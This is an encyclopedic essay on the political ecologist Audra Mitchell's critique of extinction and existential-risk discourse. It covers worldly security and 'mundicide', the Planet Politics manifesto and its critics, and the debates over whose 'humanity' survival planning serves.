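# Audra Mitchell's critique of extinction and existential-risk discourse

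## Mitchell's career and the idea of worldly security

Audra Mitchell is a scholar of international relations and political ecology, the study of how power and economic interests shape the living world. They are professor of political science at Wilfrid Laurier University in Waterloo, Ontario, and hold a federally funded Canada Research Chair in global political ecology at the Balsillie School of International Affairs. Much of Mitchell's work since 2014 is about how scientists, philosophers and governments talk about catastrophe. They argue that talk of "human extinction", "the sixth mass extinction" and "the end of the world" hides colonial violence and leaves out the perspectives of Indigenous and other marginalised peoples.

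Mitchell's home discipline, International Relations (IR), studies world politics. Its scholars have traditionally focused on how states secure themselves, why they fight and what lets them survive. The term "existential risk" comes from a different literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's desirable future potential. Under this definition, a disaster with many survivors can still count if it permanently destroys that potential, but a plague that killed half of all people would not count if the rest eventually recovered.

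The sixth mass extinction is the hypothesis that present losses of species in general are becoming comparable to the five great extinctions in the fossil record. Palaeontologists usually reserve the term "mass extinction" for episodes in which more than three-quarters of species vanished within a geologically short time. Recorded losses are still far below that level, so the hypothesis depends on how fast species are disappearing and how long that continues.

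### From peace-building to extinction

According to Wilfrid Laurier University's staff profile, *Audra Mitchell*, Mitchell completed a PhD at Queen's University Belfast in 2009, spent a year at St Andrews and then worked at York until 2015. Mitchell's early work was about political violence and what outsiders do about it. The author's note to Mitchell's *Dispatches from the Robot Wars; Or, What is Posthuman Security?* (2014) lists a book on Northern Ireland, *Lost in Transformation* (2011), a collection on peace-building edited with Oliver Richmond in the same year, and *International Intervention in a Secular Age* (2014). The Independent Social Research Foundation (ISRF), which gave Mitchell a fellowship for 2014–15, identified the concept of "humanity", the idea of intervention, and large-scale harm as three interests in this work. Mitchell pursued all three in later writing, but with a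 different view of who, or what, suffers the harm.

The fellowship was already a step in that direction. According to ISRF's *Dr Audra Mitchell* (2013), Mitchell wanted an ethical framework for the nonhumans involved in wars and disasters, from robots that kill combatants or clear mines to the animals, artefacts and ecosystems that people try to protect. In a November 2014 blog post, *The meaning of extinction?*, Mitchell wrote of a "new project on mass extinction and global ethics".

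Mitchell planned a research project titled "Mass Extinction: Indigenous Visions". In *Mass Extinction*, a summary for the ISRF, Mitchell objects that existing ideas of extinction draw only on Western secular science. Conservation schemes often use Indigenous knowledge, but as an input to scientific management programmes such as seed and gene banks. Mitchell proposed to rebuild the concept of extinction itself from Indigenous ontologies (accounts of what exists and how it is related) in the circumpolar Arctic, North America, Hawai'i, Aotearoa New Zealand, south-east Asia and Madagascar. The plan was for five to seven years of joint research, so it is evidence of Mitchell's intentions, not of any findings. The university does credit Mitchell with a partnership that supported research in 19 Indigenous communities across five countries.

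Mitchell moved to Waterloo in 2015 to take up a chair in global governance and ethics, and held it until 2018. *Three Laurier professors awarded prestigious Canada Research Chair positions* (2018) announced Mitchell's current appointment that November. Mitchell published a book, *Revenant Ecologies*, in 2023. That year Mitchell also won a federal grant of $277,301 to study what autistic people's ways of knowing can add to thinking about ecological futures (Wilfrid Laurier University, 2023). Mitchell is autistic, and their staff profile connects this research to their experience of disability.

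### What worldly security secures

The idea that joins the two halves of this career appears in Mitchell's *Only human?* (2014), an article in the journal *Security Dialogue*. Mitchell starts from the anthropologist Carolyn Nordstrom's fieldwork in the early 1990s on the civil war in Mozambique. People told Nordstrom about killing and mutilation, but their accounts did not centre on these. They also mourned fields and animals, gathering places, the daily round of planting and eating, and ancestors whose spirits they believed to dwell in the landscape. Mitchell suggests taking these accounts literally, as descriptions of a world that the war had destroyed.

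For Mitchell, a world is a web of relations among humans, other beings and places, and many such worlds exist. Mitchell takes from the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy the claim that beings exist only through one another, so without "dogs" and "stones" there would be no "humans" either. If so, nothing is harmed in isolation, and security must protect both the particular worlds that exist and the general conditions that allow such worlds to form, which Mitchell calls "worldliness".

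Mitchell tests this on a case of oil pollution in north-eastern Ecuador that campaigners call the "Rainforest Chernobyl". Texaco, which Chevron later bought, left billions of gallons of toxic waste in more than 900 unlined pits in the forest. The waste contaminated an area about the size of Rhode Island. Cancer rates rose, animals drowned in the pits, and five Indigenous groups lost some or all of their territory.

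How bad this looks depends on what one thinks security should protect. On a traditional view, it should protect the state, as the guarantor of its people, and the pits hardly threatened Ecuador's survival. Human security, an approach that the United Nations took up in the 1990s, puts the individual person first, so the cancers and the poisoned water become central concerns. Environmental security adds the soil, the rivers and the forest, though generally as resources that people need. Mitchell objects that human and environmental security protect nonhumans only as supplies, an outlook Mitchell calls "anthro-instrumentalism".

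The court's response shows why Mitchell thinks that adding up losses is not enough. In February 2011 judges in Lago Agrio awarded $18.2 billion in damages, including money to clean soil and water, build a health system, treat the sick, bring back native species and run a "community cultural reconstruction program". (A US federal court ruled in March 2014, after Mitchell's article appeared, that the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud. That affects the award more than the argument.) Even if the company had paid in full and the money had achieved everything on the list, the people who once lived by the river would be somewhere else, and so would their knowledge of it. The way of living together that connected these things would still be gone, and adding up the harms to separate victims would not count that loss.

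One reply to Mitchell is that a generous account of human interests can count the loss of places and traditions, because people care about them. Mitchell answers that this still misses relations among nonhumans, such as those between the forest's animals and its water, and that any list fixed in advance will leave something out. This is a fair answer, but Mitchell also accepts what philosophers call weak anthropocentrism, the view that humans inevitably value things from a human standpoint, though not only for their usefulness. On that view, relations among nonhumans count because people judge that they should. Worldly security is therefore closer to a generous human-centred ethics than it first appears, and the remaining difference may be in what each leads people to notice.

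Mitchell considers two other ways to include nonhumans. One is to extend existing moral categories. The philosopher Paola Cavalieri would grant human rights to any animal that has goals and wants to achieve them, and the political theorist Robyn Eckersley has asked whether "ecocide", such as the deliberate destruction of Rwanda's mountain gorillas, could justify military intervention. These proposals give officials something to act on, but they first sort beings into kinds and then treat each kind's losses separately. The other is "new materialism", whose proponents, including Jane Bennett and William Connolly, see events as produced by assemblages of people and things. When a power grid fails, for example, it has effects nobody intended. Mitchell finds this view more accurate about how worlds work but of little use in an emergency, because it makes every disaster unique, so responders have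 to start from nothing each time.

Mitchell coins the word "mundicide" for the destruction of worlds and of the conditions they need to exist. The category is general enough to apply to different cases, but it does not fix which beings belong to a world. Mitchell takes that openness from the philosopher Thomas Birch, who held that people should give "others of all sorts a chance to reveal their value", though this does not oblige anyone to protect everything.

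Under Mitchell's concept of mundicide, anyone may speak for whichever beings they think are harmed, but Mitchell gives no rule for when two people speak for worlds that cannot both continue. For example, a dam, a vaccination campaign or a new road may end one way of living together and begin another. Mitchell also faults new materialism for being unable to guide coordinated action. By that test, mundicide does about half of what it needed to do, because Mitchell presents it as a way of understanding harm, sets no legal criteria for it, and leaves its consequences for security policy to later work.

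### *Planet Politics* and its critics

Two years later Mitchell and four co-authors put the idea of worlds into a much more combative text, *Planet Politics* (Burke, Fishel and colleagues, 2016), a manifesto "from the end of IR". *Planet Politics* argues that IR claims to study the whole globe but has failed to see the planet. Its main schools treat bargaining among states as the basic reality and nature as the backdrop, and so do diplomats. The national pledges under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, for example, would miss its two-degree limit, according to the agreement's own text. The manifesto calls for IR to reorganise itself around the Anthropocene, the proposed name for an epoch in which human activity alters the Earth on a geological scale. It also argues that counts of dead animals and lost species cannot measure the moral disaster of extinction, which lies in the devastation of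 worlds.

Mitchell's *Is IR going extinct?* (2016) makes the same point about extinction, and the manifesto cites it for the claim that scholars in a discipline devoted to survival have almost nothing to say about a mass extinction. That claim is somewhat overstated. Dillon Tatum, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva about a different proposal for "planet politics", pointed out that Thomas Schelling and Hedley Bull, two of the field's classic authors, had discussed threats to the human species. Tatum did not find this reassuring, because scholars of that generation had mostly treated the danger as a problem of strategy. Burke and colleagues also weaken their case by misreporting a figure from the conservation body WWF. They write that 52% of species went extinct between 1970 and 2010, but WWF's index tracks the average size of animal populations, so a fall of 52% does not mean that half of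 all species have gone. The manifesto's own count of 617 vertebrate species lost in the wild since 1500 should have made them doubt the figure.

The practical proposals are unusually concrete for a manifesto:

- A Coal Convention, on the model of the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, would ban the mining and burning of coal.
- International law would recognise "crimes against biodiversity", so that courts could treat the destruction of a species or a large animal population as something akin to genocide.
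- Major ecosystems such as the Amazon basin, the polar regions and the Pacific Ocean might have the status of nations in the UN General Assembly.
- An Earth System Council would act and issue warnings much as the Security Council does, but by majority vote, with seats for scientists, ecosystems and species groups as well as states.

Burke and colleagues discuss the wetlands of Barataria Bay in Louisiana, which the Deepwater Horizon oil spill hit hard in 2010 and where dolphins afterwards died in unusual numbers. Existing law deals with harm to fisheries and tourism. They ask lawyers to consider a community of dolphins as analogous to a nation or an ethnic group. Poisoning the community would then be a wrong against the dolphins, and the courts would not have to prosecute each animal's death separately.

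Chandler, Cudworth and Hobden, in *Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Liberal Cosmopolitan IR*, accept that there is an ecological crisis, perhaps one that threatens civilisation, and that IR is badly equipped for it, but they reject most of the rest of the manifesto. They argue that it revives the liberal cosmopolitanism of the 1990s, which hoped that international law and institutions could govern from above the states, and the thinking that led to "humanitarian" bombing. They object especially to the line "we need not focus on who is responsible", and compare adapting to a crisis without asking who caused it to collecting the water from a leaking roof without repairing the hole. They prefer the name "Capitalocene" because it blames capitalism and the people who run it rather than humanity as a whole.

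This criticism is partly unfair. Burke and colleagues write that the world has a capitalism problem and not a coal problem, and they mention the "sacrifice zones" where poor communities live with the damage from drilling and mining. But their institutional proposals don't address the distribution of wealth. They also cite an Indian environment minister's demand for "equitable carbon space" as a sign of the arrogance of policy elites. Poor countries ask for that space because rich ones have used so much of it, and Chandler and colleagues are right to count the passage against a text that calls for social justice.

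The critics' case on law is stronger about enforcement than about alternatives. They note that states already prohibit many drugs, yet the illegal trade is enormous. They argue that a coal ban would meet richer and more powerful opponents, and that a council unable to coerce great powers would end up coercing weak ones. Their alternative, a "Non-Manifesto", calls for refusing emergency powers of every kind, challenging capitalism from below, and learning from communities that already live well with other species, such as Brazilian fishers who cooperate with dolphins. These cases show that such relations are possible, but it is much less clear how they would help close coal-fired power stations.

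Levine, Fishel and colleagues (2017) defended their manifesto against these criticisms. They deny any hidden liberal-imperialist agenda and say they had always combined governance with resistance, treating legal reform as one line of change among several. They also defend the idea that Chandler and colleagues found most absurd, that the planet is "telling us" what freedoms to give up. Chandler and colleagues argue that the planet is indifferent and that anyone who claims to relay its message is claiming a God's-eye view. Levine and colleagues reply that, in several cosmologies, the Earth and its changes do communicate. Even if this is granted, somebody has to interpret the message before a council can vote on it. Burke and Fishel's follow-up proposal for a democratic assembly to represent each "eco-region" helps, but people would still have to speak for the region.

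Mitchell's own work soon moved a long way from the manifesto's position on blame. When Wilfrid Laurier University announced the research chair in 2018, Mitchell said that they wanted to challenge the notion that extinctions are "unintended consequences or side-effects" of otherwise desirable activities. The university listed the causes Mitchell had in mind as settler colonialism, genocide, extractive capitalism and environmental racism.

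## What Mitchell means by extinction

Mitchell's objection to counting dead animals and lost species rests on a view of what extinction is. *Is IR going extinct?* argues that scholars of world politics have treated extinction as a "superlative of death", as if it were the death of one person or one city extended to everybody. Mitchell calls this a "profound category mistake" because extinction differs in kind from any number of deaths.

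### Extinction and death

IR treats extinction as the point at which survival fails because the discipline is so attached to survival. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, traces this attachment through IR's classic texts. Martin Wight called international theory "the theory of survival" and put "national extinction" next to individual death. Kenneth Waltz held that states can safely pursue other goals only after they have secured their survival.

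Mitchell's examples of the mistake include "omnicide", the killing of everyone, and "nuclear winter", the cold and darkness that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Considine notes that Mitchell thinks nuclear winter may come close to the idea that IR lacks. That seems right, because a nuclear winter would do much of its damage by removing the conditions that many kinds of living things need.

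Mitchell argues that treating extinction as a matter of life and death is a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for putting something under the wrong kind. Ryle's example is a visitor who tours every college and library in Oxford and then asks where the university is. Mitchell explains the mistake about extinction with two terms familiar from Martin Heidegger. Ontic questions are about particular things and what happens to them, such as how many whales died this year. Ontological questions are about being itself, such as what it is to be a whale and whether there can be any. Mitchell places life and death on the ontic side and extinction on the ontological side, where the relevant terms are "be(com)ing and negation". The extinction of whales means that nothing can live as a whale any more, whereas the death of one whale only reduces their number.

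The extinction of a species is distinct from the deaths of its members. Hunters killed enormous numbers of passenger pigeons while the species survived, and it went extinct in 1914 when one captive bird died. A species could also die out without any killing if its members stopped breeding.

The history of the idea also supports Mitchell, because European thinkers knew that individual animals die but long denied that a whole kind could vanish. *The ethics of species extinctions* (Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, 2023) describes a tradition from Plato to Linnaeus which held that every possible form of life must exist, so a species could disappear only locally. In *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, Moynihan connects this view to the principle that no possibility can stay unrealised for ever, which meant that anything lost had to return.

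For Mitchell, extinction destroys a "life form". In the definition quoted by Simangan (2023) in *How should IR deal with the “end of the world”?*, life forms are beings whose particular relations, bodies, life processes and senses lead them to change their surroundings in distinctive ways, so as to survive together over time. Damming streams, for example, is part of how beavers live and survive. The definition is collective, so the death of a single beaver does not count as extinction on a small scale.

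The line between extinction and death is less sharp in work close to Mitchell's. The philosopher Thom van Dooren discussed the difference with Mitchell on Australian radio in 2014. In a lecture, *The Philosophy of Extinction* (2026), he endorses Vinciane Despret's thought that an entire world is lost in extinction. Despret reasons that the world feels itself through the sensations of every being in it, so it narrows when "a being is no more". But this reasoning applies to any death. If each death permanently removes a perspective, extinction is just the largest in a series of losses, which is the view Mitchell wants to abandon. Mitchell could answer that after an ordinary death others can still live in the same way. This is a real difference, but the deaths still matter, and it only shows that a count of them leaves something out.

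### Who had said this before

The distinction between death and extinction was also less new than Mitchell's charge against IR suggests. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell wrote that death cuts off life, while extinction cuts off birth. Van Munster and Sylvest (2021) return to Schell in *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene* because they think recent writing on planet politics plays down its debts to earlier thought. In *Nuclear weapons, existentialism, and International Relations*, Van Munster (2023) adds the philosopher Günther Anders and the novelist J. G. Ballard as precedents, since both treated human existence in the nuclear age as "being-towards-extinction". None of the three was an IR scholar, so Mitchell's complaint about the discipline can stand, but IR scholars could have drawn on their work.

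Mitchell extends the charge to "contemporary discourses on catastrophe". The charge fits some views of human extinction better than others. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes a view on which extinction would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone now alive. On that view, a disaster that killed nearly everyone would be almost as bad, and extinction would be a superlative of death. Philosophers who worry about existential risk usually reject this view. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the step from killing 99% of people to killing all of them is much worse than the step from peace to killing 99%, because only the last deaths rule out all later generations. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* also counts the end of humanity's culture and future potential among the losses. These writers agree with Mitchell that extinction is more than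 a great many deaths, but they usually describe the extra loss as future human value, while Mitchell describes it as the end of a form of being.

### The inhuman

Mitchell draws on theorists of the "inhuman" to think about non-being. The term refers to forces and stretches of time that do not depend on people. Quentin Meillassoux starts from scientific statements about the Earth before life, when nobody was there to experience it. Ray Brassier considers a future universe in which thought has ended. Jean-François Lyotard had earlier used the death of the sun to ask whether thought could continue without a body. The geographer Nigel Clark writes about people's exposure to a planet whose earthquakes and climatic shifts happen regardless of how they affect people.

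In a later essay, *Extinction* (2020), Theriault and Mitchell also draw on the cultural theorist Claire Colebrook, whom they credit with showing how central the total destruction of the planet has become to Western popular culture. They add that audiences enjoy this destruction from a safe distance and imagine themselves among the few who survive it. A fantasy of surviving extinction still includes a human observer, but as Woodard (2025) notes in *Colonial Ends/Ends of Life*, nobody can experience being extinct, although a group can experience going extinct.

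Mitchell draws on these thinkers to look beyond survival. If humanity will end at some point whatever governments do, then IR cannot treat endless survival as the goal that justifies everything else. It needs what Mitchell calls a "cosmopolitics", a politics that also responds to inhuman forces, including those of extinction. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the death of the sun is billions of years away and beyond anyone's control. An outlook suited to it may be badly suited to the extinctions people are causing now, many of which they could prevent.

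### Four kinds of subject

If extinction negates a form of being, it matters which beings people have in mind. In *Beyond biodiversity and species* (2016), Mitchell names several "subjects" of extinction and argues that each raises its own ethical problems. Simangan reads the paper as a criticism of measuring extinction by the number of species lost, because that count misses both other beings that disappear and those that come afterwards.

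Discussions of extinction usually focus on species and biodiversity. A typical case is the great auk, a flightless seabird that hunters wiped out in the nineteenth century. It has a name, museum specimens and a place on the list of losses. The ethical problem is that this list leaves out other losses. Discussions of extinction also concern humanity, and Mitchell's objections to that focus need separate treatment.

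"Unloved" beings are those whose disappearance few people would mourn. When conservationists took the last wild California condors into captivity in the 1980s, they treated the birds for parasites and probably wiped out a louse that lived on no other bird. Almost nobody counts this as a failure of the condor programme. The smallpox virus is a harder case because people eradicated it on purpose. According to Wienhues and colleagues, early environmental philosophers largely agreed that it is wrong for humans to cause extinctions, but smallpox was one of the exceptions. Mitchell's category draws attention to such beings and to the need to give reasons for letting them go, though for smallpox those reasons are overwhelming.

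Absent or non-relational beings are those with which people have no relationship. O'Key (2023), in *Extinction in Public*, cites an estimate of about eight million species on Earth, of which science knows some two million, so perhaps most extinctions happen to species that nobody has described and nobody can mourn by name. Even known animals can be partly inaccessible to people. Van Dooren says that humans must remain largely unable to imagine the worlds snails sense through chemicals.

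These beings are a problem for any ethics based on care for particular creatures, because caring for a creature requires some acquaintance with it. They are also hard to reconcile with Mitchell's idea of worldly security, which rests on the claim that beings exist only through one another. The two are consistent if "non-relational" means lacking a relationship with humans, since the beetle had relations with its forest. But then someone has to defend relations that no human has observed, and the most practical way to do that is to protect the whole forest.

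### Biologists' and philosophers' definitions

Biologists have a much simpler account. *The epistemological implications of species extinction* quotes the plainest version, that a species is extinct when its last member has died. Alroy and Brook (2024), in *What is extinction research?*, shift the emphasis to the group. Their essay sets out what belongs in a journal on extinction, and they require three things:

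- The system under study must include a reproducing community of individuals that may collectively cease to exist.
- It must be extinct already or at risk of extinction.
- The research must be mainly about documenting or explaining this.

A species can go extinct at different times under the two accounts. *Strained encounters of the anthropogene* discusses a story by Tatsuaki Ishiguro in which scientists have one baby mouse of its species and know of no mate for it. By the plainest definition, the species survives until the mouse dies, but its reproducing community is already gone.

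Alroy and Brook take a broader view of extinction than Mitchell's picture of extinction science suggests. They count languages and whole ecosystems among the things that can go extinct, and they welcome philosophical work on human extinction. They also don't define extinction as the most extreme form of death, since a community can cease to exist without an unusual number of deaths.

Mitchell's complaint that existing concepts draw only on Western science has better support in the philosophical literature. Wienhues and colleagues acknowledge that their survey, which covers mostly English-language analytic philosophy, cannot represent Indigenous philosophies. This focus omits, for example, the Anishinaabeg idea that extinction is a broken treaty with nonhuman persons, which O'Key mentions.

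Within those limits, Wienhues and colleagues show that philosophers define extinction differently. They disagree about what a species is, and many distinguish morally between natural and human-caused extinctions, or between single losses and mass extinction. Most mean "final" extinction, in which every member of the species has died. Some are also concerned with "functional" extinction, in which members survive but the species no longer plays its former ecological role.

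These views differ on the whitebark pine, a tree of the high mountains of western North America. A bird called Clark's nutcracker plants new trees by burying the pine's seeds, which grizzly bears also eat. An introduced fungus has killed the pines across much of their range, though many are still alive. By Alroy and Brook's standard, the pine is at risk but not yet extinct, because a reproducing community remains. The philosopher Christopher Preston, whom Wienhues and colleagues quote, treats it as functionally extinct and describes the change as "a loss of arrangement". Mitchell's definition suggests a similar conclusion, because it includes a life form's particular relations, which can fail while trees are still standing.

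Mitchell's concept allows an earlier warning here, while repair is still possible. But it is a worse test of whether extinction has happened, because relations among living things change all the time and the definition does not specify how much change ends a life form. If another bird took over the planting, one could say either that the pine's form of life had survived or that a new one had replaced it. Alroy and Brook's standard is easier to apply, but it can be met only after the arrangement has gone. An agency could sensibly use Mitchell's concept to decide what to look for and the biological standard to record extinctions.

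### Gratitude and prevention

At the end of *Is IR going extinct?*, Mitchell proposes an ethics that replaces stories of tragedy with gratitude and a welcome for "the possibility of new worlds, even in the face of finitude". Human existence is one thing to be grateful for, since nothing guaranteed it. O'Key points out that earlier mass extinctions allowed other forms of life to spread, and humans descend from mammals that flourished after the dinosaurs died out.

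Someone who welcomes what comes after extinction may have less reason to prevent it. Simangan takes Mitchell's argument some way in this direction, suggesting that IR can reduce its anxiety about human extinction by welcoming future life forms, and that the end of this world for humanity is also the beginning of others. This may ease anxiety, but it is a poor reason to accept extinction, because the new worlds do nothing for the beings that have died out, and life has taken millions of years to recover its variety after past mass extinctions. The philosopher Holmes Rolston, whom Wienhues and colleagues quote, holds that natural extinctions open doors and human-caused ones close them. That contrast may be too neat, but it is a reason not to take comfort from the life that flourished after the asteroid.

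Mitchell's wording supports a more limited claim. In the passages that Considine quotes, Mitchell attacks the "fetishism of survival" in connection with dominant ideas of the human, and the demand to preserve present norms and ways of human life "at all costs". This is compatible with wanting people to live. Mitchell's definition of a life form even includes the effort to survive together, so a general indifference to survival would make little sense. Elsewhere, Burke and colleagues, including Mitchell, explicitly call for the will needed for "our continued survival", and Theriault and Mitchell say they are not asking readers to disregard dire warnings about mass extinction. Gratitude also usually gives people a reason to look after what they have received.

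In some cases, giving up the rule of survival at all costs would also make extinction less likely. Considine describes how nuclear-armed states justify their weapons as the ultimate guarantee of their survival, although using them could destroy everyone. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its "very survival" was at stake. A government that would rather risk human extinction than its own defeat follows the rule that Mitchell rejects. Mitchell's argument is much less helpful for deciding how much to spend on measures such as monitoring for new diseases, because rejecting "at all costs" rules out only unlimited spending.

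## The critique of "humanity" and "the end of the world"

Anyone who wants humanity to survive needs some idea of who belongs to it and what ought to last. In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’* (2020), Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury, a researcher in science and technology studies, examine these ideas and ask whose world people expect to end. They study a popular genre on "human extinction", "global catastrophic risks" and ecological apocalypse, in which scientists, political scientists and journalists tell a wide public which threats are gravest and how to protect the future of humanity.

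The argument against the genre has four steps:

1. Its writers claim to speak for humanity as a whole.
2. They model "humanity" and "the world" on one way of life, that of prosperous and mostly white societies.
3. Other peoples have already lived through the end of their worlds, through conquest, slavery and the loss of their lands.
4. Writers who put "the end of the world" in the future, as a single event, therefore discount those losses.

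Mitchell and Chaudhury also conclude that the genre's motive is "securing white futures" rather than a general concern with the future. This stronger claim needs separate evidence, because a writer can overlook one group's losses without meaning to secure another group's future.

### Who counts as humanity

Writers on human extinction do speak for everyone, since extinction would kill everyone. The claim that they have one way of life in mind is harder to show. It owes something to the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that people treat a Western bourgeois conception of the human, which she calls "Man", as if it were the human itself. In *After the end of the world?*, Chipato and Chandler (2023) count Mitchell and Chaudhury among the IR scholars who build on Wynter and similar thinkers.

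One of Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples is a 2008 book chapter by the economist Robin Hanson on how a hundred survivors of a global catastrophe might rebuild. In the passage, which he reproduces in *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson writes that so few people could not support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. They might have to start with hunting and gathering, take up farming as their numbers grew, and only then consider a return to industry. Mitchell and Chaudhury object that this treats history as a series of "stages" ending in a society like those of the modern West.

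Hanson's point about numbers is reasonable, since a hundred people cannot staff a steelworks. But it doesn't follow that survivors should try to build an industrial society. Today's hunter-gatherers are also not left over from an earlier stage of development, because their societies have as long a history as any other.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk is more open to criticism because it covers the loss of humanity's desirable potential as well as extinction, and somebody has to decide what is desirable. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes of human extinction and their likelihood, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report Cremer and Kemp's argument that Bostrom's own vision of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, and that most people alive today would probably not share it.

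The critique of "humanity" does not weaken the case for preventing extinction, because if every human being dies, it makes no difference whose idea of humanity was the standard one. The critique therefore applies most strongly to plans for recovery and ideals of the distant future, and much less to attempts to keep everyone alive.

### Worlds that have already ended

Theriault and Mitchell's essay *Extinction* states the claim about past losses most clearly. They take it from the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Powys Whyte, who wrote in 2017 that colonial occupation has forced Indigenous peoples to "inhabit what our ancestors would have likely characterized as a dystopian future". Settlers destroyed plants and animals that were integral to Indigenous ways of life. On Whyte's account, an author who dreads a ruined future is describing conditions that other people already live in.

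The scale of some of these losses supports Whyte. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, an essay from the climate-justice movement, also argues from experience that fear of a coming apocalypse reminds people whose worlds are already broken how forgotten they have always been.

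By Bostrom's definition, the conquest of the Americas was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity as a whole kept its potential. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods criticise the assumption that genocides matter less than mass extinctions (The Good Robot, *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*). Defenders of the definition can reply that calling extinction worse does not make genocide a small disaster. They can hold that the conquest ended many worlds and that human extinction would end all the rest, including those that Indigenous peoples have kept going.

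That reply is correct, so the fourth step of the argument does not follow logically from the others. The step may still be true as a claim about attention, because people who define a category of disaster to set priorities will tend to study and fund what falls inside it.

Theriault and Mitchell apply the critique to "The Uninhabitable Earth" (2017), a magazine essay by the journalist David Wallace-Wells about what climate change could do. Wallace-Wells wrote that the present mass extinction has only just begun and that "so much more dying is coming". Theriault and Mitchell ask who is dying, who is causing the deaths, and for whom the Earth is becoming uninhabitable. They place the essay in a genre that some critics call "apocalypse porn". They also quote its suggestion, near the end, that having engineered our own doomsday, "surely we will find a way to engineer our way out of it". They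 read this as a promise that mass extinction is inevitable but need not include "us", which they take to mean modern Western readers.

This is a little hard on Wallace-Wells. In that passage he is describing the confidence of the climate scientists he interviewed, and elsewhere he mentions particular victims, such as sugarcane workers in El Salvador with kidney disease. The complaint about "we" is stronger, because the pronoun covers both the people who burned most of the fuel and the people who stand to lose most, and these are mostly different people.

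Theriault and Mitchell think this vagueness does harm. Colonists long treated the disappearance of Indigenous peoples, and of animals such as wolves and bison, as inevitable. Describing extinction as something that simply happens to humanity makes that belief easier to hold, because no one is identified as having to stop what they are doing. It also leaves out what Indigenous writers call "survivance", the active survival of peoples whom others expected to disappear. Theriault and Mitchell see a similar evasion in schemes that put a price on biodiversity so that the rich world can "offset" the damage it does. These schemes pay the owners of capital while the damage continues.

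Theriault and Mitchell conclude that readers should take the warnings seriously but also examine what the rhetoric "may conceal and legitimize". Their criticism would hold even if every prediction in Wallace-Wells's essay came true, because they object to how he describes victims and causes, not to his forecast.

### Whose survival people plan for

John Halstead, who has written on climate change and longtermism, argued that human extinction would be terrible for the many non-white people now alive and for the many who might live later, so work to prevent it is very good for them. He was answering the charge that longtermism is racist, not Mitchell and Chaudhury in particular. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority because so many people may live in it. Halstead made this simple objection in the comments on *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*,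 a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited resources.

Another commenter agreed that critics overstate the racism charge but offered two hypothetical cases. In one, a very rich, nearly all-white group builds enough bunkers for the species to survive a catastrophe. In the other, governments do enough about climate change to avert extinction but not enough to spare most of the global South. In both cases, humanity survives but most non-white people do badly. The commenter concluded that planners should bring in a wider range of people.

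Halstead answered that these cases are invented. Most longtermists work on AI and biological risks, and he could not see how that work would have such effects. Another participant gave a real example: many effective altruists had moved their money and effort from global health and poverty to the long-term future. Halstead replied that this harms the global poor only if future people count for less than present ones. But a poor person who goes without a malaria net gets nothing back when somebody else benefits in a hundred years, and several participants pointed out that many people reject treating one person's loss and another's gain as interchangeable.

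Halstead is right that preventing extinction does not serve white people alone, but his argument does not settle how planners should share out protection. A system that detects new diseases early could protect almost everyone, whereas a bunker protects only the people who have a place in it. The participant who raised the shift in funding said that he would probably accept some loss to the world's poor for a small reduction in extinction risk, but added that "I shouldn't decide for them". This is close to Mitchell and Chaudhury's question about who speaks for humanity, which remains even if Halstead's calculations are correct.

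### "Securing white futures"

To show that a genre exists to secure white futures, Mitchell and Chaudhury would have to rule out more ordinary reasons for its writers' omissions, such as ignorance, academic habit or a sincere belief that extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Their treatment of Hanson shows how difficult this is.

In his chapter, Hanson suggests stocking a refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers" and their tools. They would need to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully" until it was time to come out, and might take turns with others from a protected region where they kept up their skills. Mitchell and Chaudhury write that Hanson "quite literally suggests" imprisoning and enslaving living people of colour so that whiteness can regenerate. Hanson replies that he meant to hire such people and pay them enough to gain their consent. He says he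 didn't much care about their race, and asks how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

Hanson's passage does not support the accusation of slavery. He mentions no force, and "disciplined" most naturally describes a quality the residents would need. But he doesn't mention hiring them either, and he lists people alongside tools as things to put in a refuge. He gives them the job of restarting humanity without considering what they might want. Mitchell and Chaudhury's milder charge, that writers in this genre treat people of colour as instruments, fits the passage fairly well.

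Hanson's question about whiteness has an answer if the word refers to a social order rather than ancestry. Mitchell and Chaudhury seem to use it that way, since they accuse the genre of wanting to rebuild "existing power structures". But then they need to explain what makes industrial society white, which is hard to do given that Japan, South Korea and China also industrialized.

Reasoning that doesn't involve race can also lead to unequal conclusions. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in his doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. In practice, other things are seldom equal because it usually costs far less to save a life in a poor country, and Beckstead's defenders complain that critics lift a few sentences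 from a 198-page thesis. Even so, under his argument lives rank partly by their contribution to growth, and most of the people who rank lower are not white. This is good evidence that concern for humanity's future can lead people to discount some lives, but poor evidence that they wish to secure a white future.

Other scholars have found patterns like Mitchell and Chaudhury's in fiction. *We are the world (but only at the end of the world)* uses disaster films such as *The Day After Tomorrow* and *2012* to trace a racial logic in universal concern for "the future of humanity". *Whose Apocalypse?* calls popular apocalyptic stories a form of "white property" because they reserve the future for Western fantasies. Such readings can show what audiences have learned to imagine, but they don't explain why epidemiologists worry about pandemics.

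### BIPOC futurisms and their critics

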